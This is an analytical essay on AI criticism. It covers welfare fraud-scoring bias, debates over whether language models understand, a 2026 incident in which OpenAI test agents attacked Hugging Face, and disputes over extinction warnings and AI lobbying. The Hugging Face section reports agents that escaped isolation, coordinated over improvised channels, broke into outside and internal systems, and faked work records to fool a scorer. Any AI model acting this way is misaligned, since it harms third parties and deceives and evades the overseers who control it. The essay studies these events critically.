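A model used by many employers can also shut an applicant out of all of them, which a single biased manager cannot do. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject half of all good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has about a 0.1 percent chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and it rejects the same people each time, the chance is 50 percent. Real employers fall between these extremes, since managers share prejudices and companies use models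 differently. This is a reason to worry about the technology even if each of its decisions is no worse than a person's, although one shared mistake is easier to find and correct than ten separate ones.

### Fair scores for bad purposes

Many critics would not change their minds even if every gap closed. "A Mulching Proposal" (2019), by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, makes this point through satire. It imagines a company that turns old people into food and uses an algorithm to select them. An audit finds that the algorithm selects white men too often, so the company corrects the bias, explains its decisions and lets people appeal. The company still turns old people into food, even though its system is now fair, accountable and transparent by common standards.

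The opponents of Smart Check had a serious version of this argument. The council of benefit recipients pointed out that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and called the model disproportionate. The low fraud rate supports their objection, because even a score much better than anything Amsterdam had would flag mostly honest people. If it found 80 percent of frauds and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of honest applicants, then out of 1,000 applicants it would flag 24 frauds and about 49 honest people, so about two flags in three would be wrong. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with constant paperwork, officials who distrusted claimants, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living.

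This is a good answer, but it changes the claim. If the purpose is wrong, it is also wrong when caseworkers pursue it, and deleting the model leaves the injustice in place. Amsterdam's claimants went back to the process van der Vliet had already called discriminatory. The objection also does not apply to every model. Few people think it wrong for a hospital to look for its sickest patients, so a fairer score there made a worthwhile service fairer.

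De Zwart, the adviser who wanted Amsterdam to look for people missing out on benefits, raised an objection that falls between the two. He doubted that a government should use data on past behaviour to predict what a person will do next. A caseworker who relies on experience does something similar, but less systematically and with the person's own file in front of her.

The defenders usually reply that the state has to check some applications because it has a duty to pay benefits only to those entitled to them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asked why people hold models to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a city chooses to buy a model and could spend the money on something else. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, recalled discussing this with a colleague, who suggested hiring more people to talk to residents directly.

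### A trial with three groups

A fair comparison would need to include that alternative. A city could randomly divide new applications into three groups. Caseworkers would screen the first group as they do now, and a model would screen the second. Caseworkers would also screen the third, but the city would spend the model's budget on staff who help people fill in their forms and correct mistakes before they become debts. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. If a staff member cost €80,000 a year, that money would pay for one for nearly seven years.

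Besides fraud, the city would have to count how many people in each group faced a needless investigation, how many ended up in debt to the city, and how many received what the law entitled them to, with separate figures for women, migrants and parents. The same investigators would have to check a random sample from each group without knowing which group each case came from. Otherwise the model would be rated as accurate for reproducing the investigators' habits in its training data.

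A trial like this could take more than a year. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 10 percent of applicants and the city wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 7 percent. By the usual formula, it needs about 1,350 people in each of the three groups, or about 4,050 in all. To test this separately for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, it needs about 8,100. The pilot handled nearly 1,600 applications in about three months, and at that rate reaching 8,100 would take at least 15 months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months.

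If the model wrongly flagged fewer people in every group than the caseworkers did, the strict claim would be false for that city. If designers in several cities corrected their models and the bias kept returning against the same disadvantaged people, while caseworkers with the same budget did better, the claim would look much stronger. If the third group, who got help with their forms, made so few mistakes that investigators found almost nothing, the city would have little reason to score anyone, and the argument about bias could matter less.

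## Whether the machine itself can be a source of danger

A welfare score has no effect until an official acts on it. An AI agent, by contrast, can run programs, send messages and use passwords without anyone approving each step, so it can do damage that nobody decided on. Critics tend to blame such damage on the company that built the agent and set it running. Many safety researchers also blame the company, but they think the agent's behaviour is itself a danger. A third group expects people to control AI much as they control other powerful machinery.

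### Parrots, tools and goals

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute DAIR, argue that "AI" is mainly a marketing term. In their view, talk of machines that think or decide makes the software look more impressive than it is and hides the people behind it. On their podcast that year, they mocked OpenAI's "synthetic text extruder" and the "delusions of grandeur" they saw in work on alignment (Bender and Hanna, 2025). In April 2026, they ridiculed Anthropic's talk of "moral education" for chatbots in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Anthropic Imagines a Very Special Boy* (2026).

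"Stochastic Parrots", the paper Bender and Gebru wrote before Gebru left Google, describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had defended this idea in 2020 with a story. Two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually takes one person's place. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it cannot give a useful answer.

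Bender and Koller wanted to show that nobody can learn meaning from text alone, and a model's performance could not easily refute that. But the ending of their octopus story also implies that replies produced without understanding will fail when something depends on them. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written so much about bears. If they do so without understanding, understanding is less necessary for useful advice than the story suggests.

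In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become as important as electricity, but deny that it is like a new species that people will struggle to control. They also expect its effects to take decades, because organisations adopt inventions slowly. For example, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

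Safety is another reason for organisations to adopt AI slowly. One program for spotting sepsis in hospital patients did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of much more capable systems by limiting what the systems can reach and monitoring what they do. They expect this to make up a growing share of human work.

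Safety researchers usually set aside the question of whether a model understands or feels anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that someone playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it. Similarly, we can call a system goal-directed if it keeps reaching the same result by new routes when the usual one is blocked, and we can test for this without a theory of consciousness.

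### How the doubts about capability have held up

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Christiano's comparison of one month of AI mathematics in 2026 with the whole previous decade is hard to check, but individual results are not, because a proof's validity does not depend on whether its author understood it.

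METR measures progress on longer work by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Can AI Go Rogue?*, by SuanNi, reports that the strongest agents have reached time horizons of more than two working days in METR's tests, and that they have finished software projects in hours that would take people weeks. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

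An agent that completes a task half the time is far from dependable. If a job consists of five such tasks and any failure ruins it, the agent will finish the job about 3 percent of the time. SuanNi adds that the agents showed poor judgement, and that their attempts to operate without permission failed under thorough investigation. Bender and Hanna are therefore right to distrust a company that offers agents as replacements for staff. But an attacker who can try many times needs only one success. If each of 500 independent attempts has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 percent.

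The claim that language models only produce plausible text has become hard to defend as a prediction of what they can do, but the argument about power doesn't depend on it. Rotterdam's model was weak, and it still harmed people because officials acted on its scores. A stronger model would give its owner more power. Critics can hold that companies must answer for what their models do, regardless of how capable the models are.

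Some critics have also taken the danger of machine behaviour seriously. "Stochastic Parrots" warns, in a passage Willison quotes, that systems built to mimic people convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms". A machine can harm people by misleading them about what it is, even if it means nothing by its words.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do. It meant to isolate every agent from the internet and the other agents.

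The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

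The agents on the board divided up the work. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and closer to a fifth on 9 July. Others recruited agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but could produce information for the rest. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but they still duplicated work and clashed.

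The trouble began mainly with tasks that could not be done. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. The chance that a given task would come up was therefore about 47 times as high if no model had solved it:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They did not simply hand them in, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how this scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

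OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The investigators give a slightly different motive, which fits the events better because the agents already had the flags. An early article in Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. This no longer seems plausible, since many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One, quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, gave as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one agent refused to take part.

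Words such as "expected" and "motive" can be shorthand for observable behavior, so one can use them without accepting what Bender and Hanna deny. The agents wrote that the scorer would check their records, and then acted as they would if that were true. Their actions matter because the writing alone would be weak evidence, since a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its decision, as the hiring tests showed.

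Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, which does not fit the simple picture of a machine that pursues its own score at any cost. OpenAI offers a plausible explanation. It had trained its models to work with one another through an official tool, and training had also rewarded some of them for improvising their own channels. Training had rewarded cheating too, as when an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original. Such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model.

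Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7 percent of the records contained faked entries, all of them small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent said it was trying to fool people.

The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information. The records were too long to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data, invented differences between two sets of records and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of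 agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents were trying to do. The researchers' remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse.

OpenAI had several chances to stop all this. The dates below come from OpenAI's own report, except for Hugging Face's decision to cut off access, which Wijk and colleagues mention.

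| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Some took control of a shared service used for installing software | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
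| 4–5 July | Heavy use put the service out of action | Staff found the intrusion, took the service offline and closed the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Agents found a new way to leave messages and reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19–20 July | Agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, linked it to Hugging Face and began to contain it |

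### Takeover, negligence or an excuse

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports. She fears that later swarms will hide their tracks better and that companies may cover up what they find. Nobody can measure her percentage, because it depends on how hard the missing steps are. One important missing step is that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). The models kept running on the company's own computers, so the company could switch them off. Agents that could run elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

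Others saw mainly a security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds large gaps in how OpenAI monitored and governed its agents. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard says he was surprised to learn that OpenAI had not been reviewing agents' whole sequences of actions.

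In the same article, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" because the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepted the word in the sense that the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended. The detailed reports, which appeared after Woodward spoke, support Hobbhahn's view. The agents had been instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

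OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The two failures are hard to separate, because better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but agents that accepted that their task was impossible would have needed much less isolation.

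In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products can make such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer. That is a large improvement, if outsiders confirm it. Roughly, it would have reduced the 700 attackers in July to about seven. Seven might have achieved little without the others, but a single agent started the main message board. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the old monitoring alerted them two weeks before it and they let the test continue.

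This history is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, although it partly supports them. An ordinary control worked on 27 June, which suggests no exotic method was needed. But a company with every reason to understand the danger ignored it. Their point about slow adoption doesn't help their case either, because OpenAI didn't have to wait for customers before running the model at scale.

The Contrarian objects less to the facts than to how people present them, and calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink". The term comes from Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), where it means an arrangement that leaves nobody answerable for a decision. In one of his examples, staff of the Dutch airline KLM put 440 squirrels through a shredder in 1999 because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following company policy, the company was following government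 instructions, and nobody seemed to have chosen the result. On this view, OpenAI should have said "look at this weapon we made and the crime we did with it" rather than speaking as if it had discovered a mysterious creature.

In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) similarly criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation. She thinks such language distracts from OpenAI's human failures. The language is appealing partly because of how models are built. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) points out that they calculate with numbers but produce English, so the message board looked like people talking.

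A text published by the National Education Policy Center applies the accountability argument to misuse. When OpenAI describes how other people use its models for bad ends, the text argues, it draws attention away from its own role in building the technology and making it so easy to use. OpenAI also chose not to watermark its models' text, although watermarking would have made misuse harder. That choice weakens the defense the company could offer, that its tool is neutral.

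In Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio gives the most detailed version of the case about Hugging Face. He argues that OpenAI removed the safeguards, set tasks with no answer and left a way out. He also objects to the phrase "1,200 agents" because nearly all of them were instances of the same model, and he calls them a "stochastic flock". He accepts that such systems succeed at tasks, so his argument is stronger than one that depends on their being useless. But he overstates OpenAI's negligence in places. The company disabled only some safeguards, and its monitoring did raise an alert, though staff did not act on it.

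His point about copies can also support the opposing view. A thousand copies bring less variety than a thousand different people would, so they may all miss the same solution, but they may also all make the same bad choice. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. If a criminal had tried to recruit 533 strangers, many more would probably have refused.

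The timeline supports the claim that people at OpenAI were responsible, but the machine could still have been dangerous, and calling it dangerous is not necessarily making excuses. In English law, the Animals Act 1971 normally makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was careful. A claimant can sue a tiger's keeper without proving that the tiger is only a tool. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, similarly concludes that AI laboratories are responsible for their models and do not fully control them.

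### A dispute on the left

Left-wing writers who agree about corporate power disagreed sharply over the incident. The Nation criticises progressives who shrugged off the reports. Its main example is Gebru. When someone asked her to debunk a vivid account of the break-in, she compared the job to explaining that the Cookie Monster is not real. The magazine accepts that agents have no feelings. It says people who doubt an imminent takeover still have reason to worry, because criminals could direct a similar swarm at a water supply. It also lists incidents at other AI companies, saying that Anthropic's agents had broken into four companies and Meta's into one.

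Those cases count against the idea that OpenAI was uniquely careless. But because the companies train and test their models in similar ways, the cases do not show whether the common cause is the models themselves or carelessness across the industry.

The Contrarian agrees that the attack demonstrated a dangerous technology but disputes that the machine's agency is the important part. It also distrusts the investigators, describing one METR employee as a true believer in an approaching singularity. Such a belief could affect how someone interprets an agent's motives, but it wouldn't change the number of messages.

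Prospect was responding to the extinction warnings that followed, not to the report on the break-in. It quotes Bender's complaint that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and put everyone else in the "sceptics box". It also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks regulating a "future fantasy" means losing sight of who holds power now. The magazine accepts that AI already causes harm and could help people spread disinformation or disrupt the internet.

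Stilgoe's advice to govern "the technology in front of us" has become harder to follow. OpenAI's research model was not for sale, and nobody outside the company could have complained about it or switched it off, but it still broke into another company's systems. A law that covered only what companies sell would have missed it. The Nation has the better argument here, because a model's unintended behaviour caused a present harm.

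The critics have a stronger case about much of the academic writing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 entries. They read the 81 that remained after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. They report that many of these papers compare AI with human beings or rely on speculation about machine consciousness, while few consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. But they searched in September 2024, long before the break-in, and chose papers mainly about existential risk, so they would probably have missed an experiment on reward hacking that never mentions extinction. Their review shows that a particular literature has neglected power, but we cannot use it to predict what agents will do.

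### Attempts, break-ins and silence

Breakthrough Journal says that every high-profile incident so far has come from tests designed to push models to their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. It compares the tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails. The comparison is a good one, but in this case the failure affected someone outside the test.

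The journal also calls misalignment incoherent, because people use the word both when a model obeys a request for a weapon and when it disobeys an instruction. This is a fair criticism of loose usage, but it matters less once we say whose intentions we mean. The agents broke clear instructions from OpenAI.

Evidence that ordinary safeguards work could persuade many safety researchers to worry less. If companies isolated their tests properly, acted on alerts and had to pay for any damage, and the incidents then stopped while the models became more capable, what happened in July 2026 would look like an early industrial accident, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if agents kept looking for ways out under those conditions, and outside investigators confirmed it, critics could no longer blame the whole problem on a careless company.

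Investigators running this test would have to count attempted break-ins as well as successful ones, because good security can stop agents from succeeding without making them less likely to try. They would also need a great many trials. If 1,000 independent agents made no attempt, investigators could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of attempts was below about 0.3 percent, because at that rate there is still about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts in 1,000 trials. The same rate among 30,000 agents would produce 90 attempts on average. Agents that can influence one another are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Models that recognise a test might also behave better than they otherwise would.

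Fewer published reports would also be poor evidence that the behaviour had become rarer, because companies could simply have stopped making them. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much about the incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address its cause. The July investigation covered neither question. If agents stopped improvising channels and cheating once a company stopped rewarding these behaviours, the critics' emphasis on human choices would have led to a practical remedy. The safety researchers would have the better explanation if the behaviour came back in models trained without those rewards.

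Neither result would refute the accountability argument, because OpenAI chose to train the model, run it and continue after the June alert. Neither result would settle whether a language model means what it writes. A critic can hold OpenAI accountable and deny that language models mean what they write, and still accept that an agent with no understanding can break into a company.

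## Whether talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the heads of the largest AI companies told the public that their products might become impossible to control. Many critics suspect that these warnings are self-serving. They say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, advertises the product, leads to rules that suit the biggest firms, and pushes governments to compete for the technology. Writers often treat these four claims as one, although each needs different evidence and they don't fit together well. For example, a company that wanted lawmakers to leave its business alone would be taking a risk by telling them that the business could kill everyone.

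### Distraction

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes their editorial. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of an AI doomsday makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain.

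They divided the participants at random. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI threatening humanity. Another read about AI's current problems, such as bias, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Across the experiments, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

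The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none of those effects existed, three or four would probably pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher. Working back from the published figures, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so the headlines could still distract people slightly from present harms.

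Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings about extinction had not kept the public engaged, whereas warnings about jobs and mental health raised concern. If people paid so little attention to extinction, it can hardly have drawn much attention away from other issues, at least before the events of 2026.

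However, Hoes and Gilardi report ratings, and a participant can give every risk nine out of ten, while a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which risks to fund. They also measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, not of years of news coverage. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

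In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but argue that one version of them gets far too much money and influence. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put $336 million into AI safety research on alignment. Its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

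They blame a way of calculating. Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or a hundred million lives, and no welfare scandal could compete with that. Some longtermists do reason this way. But the case for preventing loss of control doesn't need future people. If there were a 1 percent chance that everyone now alive would die, the expected loss would be about 80 million lives. Someone who rejects Bostrom's calculation still has to decide whether 1 percent is a reasonable estimate.

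The $336 million shows that safety research has a wealthy funder. It would be evidence of distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and effective altruists might well have spent it on malaria or pandemics. Other donors still fund work on present harms. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme on issues such as work, education and democracy. In the Senate, Heinrich and his colleagues held nine forums on AI in 2023, and only one was mainly about alignment and doomsday scenarios. Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

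A British case supports AlgorithmWatch better. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, when ministers were speaking openly about extinction. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not focus on bias, though it could have studied discrimination. But by then ministers were mainly talking about crime and national security, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with the change.

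*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides the distraction claim into steps. Critics would have to show that talk of extinction increases investment, lets executives dominate policy, and turns public debate and legislation towards the future, and then that these effects reduce action on current harms. Swoboda and colleagues find the claim "largely unsupported". For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the distraction claim were true.

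Their method is sensible, but they rely on a few favourable examples, and a count would be better. One of the writers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Newsom's decisions a year later gave their argument less support. He signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss staff. But he also signed a law on companion chatbots, and he objected to SB 7 as too broad.

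Budgets and staffing would be better evidence than anecdotes of this kind. Researchers could track both at the same regulators and foundations from 2020 onwards, and see whether work on discrimination shrank where work on catastrophe grew.

### Advertising

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and spreads it. Suppose a company boasts that its software can steer people's behaviour. A critic who believes the boast and warns that such power is terrible repeats the company's marketing to people who would have distrusted it from the company. Vinsel's examples included Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the film *The Social Dilemma*. He mostly criticized academics and journalists, so his idea can also apply to critics of AI who exaggerate what a risk score can do. Executives who warn that their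 product might overpower humanity are advertising it more directly, because they are also telling investors how powerful it is.

The timing looks suspicious. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic had by then confidentially submitted draft papers for a share offering, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Quartz had already described an essay Amodei published in January as partly a "positioning statement". In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, the antitrust writer Stoller (2026) accuses executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" just before an offering that would make many of Anthropic's staff rich.

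Some of Stoller's own evidence weighs against his argument. Much of the alarm began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", publicity that nobody planning a share sale would want. According to an editor's note above Stoller's article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had since called it "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public then.

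Defenders of the companies reply that warnings hurt the companies too much to be advertising. OpenAI has paused some training over safety concerns. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two thirds of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that after those elections Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a great many subpoenas. Data centres and hacks, as well as the warnings, turned voters against AI.

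Lost revenue is harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and its dispute with the Pentagon certainly put government business at risk. The blogger thezvi considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, but agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, and says that at other times it doesn't. One such sacrifice could also work as publicity. Anthropic at first let only a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies, use its model Mythos, and later added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Restricting sales reduces revenue for a while, but a bank may want a model more after hearing that it is too dangerous for general release.

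AlgorithmWatch argues that a company can warn about extinction without threatening its profits. It keeps them if AI stays under control, and they no longer matter if everyone dies. This is a good argument about vague warnings, but it is weaker against a proposal to slow the company's own research, because that would affect its business within months.

Even if every warning were an advertisement, the danger could still be real. Suppose someone puts the chance that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous at 10 percent, and then hears Anthropic say that it is. By Bayes' rule,

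odds afterwards = odds before × P(warning if dangerous) / P(warning if safe)

If a company would issue the warning whether or not the danger is real, in order to impress investors, a listener who started at 10 percent should stay there. If the company is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, the odds rise from 1/9 to 2/9, which is about 18 percent. A selfish motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 10 percent, just as vaccine makers' interest in warning about epidemics is no reason to think epidemics less likely.

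A sceptic should discount what Anthropic says and look at what outsiders have seen, such as the records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. To test Vinsel's idea that the warnings are advertising, journalists would need the companies' sales material. The idea fits if salespeople quote the warnings to customers, and fits poorly if their managers tell them to play the warnings down.

### Rules that suit the biggest firms

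Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. A large company can gain from a strict rule if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay $10 million a year for a safety audit. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 20 percent for one that takes in $50 million.

Legislators can avoid this by exempting small firms. The heaviest duties in SB 53, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a very large model. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would be exempt from them. A challenger just above the threshold would still spend about 2 percent of its revenue on such an audit, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company would spend.

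In September Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to bring in countries such as China. He promised that Anthropic would take the first step without waiting for others. Readers who suspect that the proposal serves the companies would point to his claim that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

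Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them when they get in the company's way. Karpf, who has long studied what technology executives write, focuses on the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the state requires banks to accept those supervisors. Karpf expects that evaluators without such backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He thinks evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs there. The first results give him some support, since METR's researchers could not publish what they saw at Anthropic.

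Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei asked governments to impose the evaluators on every leading company, and his November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to thezvi, Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would cancel the states' rules.

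Such a law would favour Anthropic if it limited how fast models may improve, but not if it capped how capable they may become. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 80. If every company may improve by at most 10 points a year, Anthropic can keep its 20-point lead. If no model may score above 110 until safety tests catch up, Anthropic has to wait at 110 and the rival can draw level.

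The large AI companies have mostly spent money fighting each other over regulation. If talk of extinction were a scheme to obtain convenient rules, they should be paying for those rules together. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. Before the bill passed, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European arrangements instead. In the 2026 midterms, each side had its own network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections.

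| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | One national framework with lighter rules |
| Money raised | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | $125 million, from donors including Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spent on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

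The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The other figures come from NDTV Profit, which published them before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races. The number of winners is a weak measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The Democratic primary involving Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, is more informative. He lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

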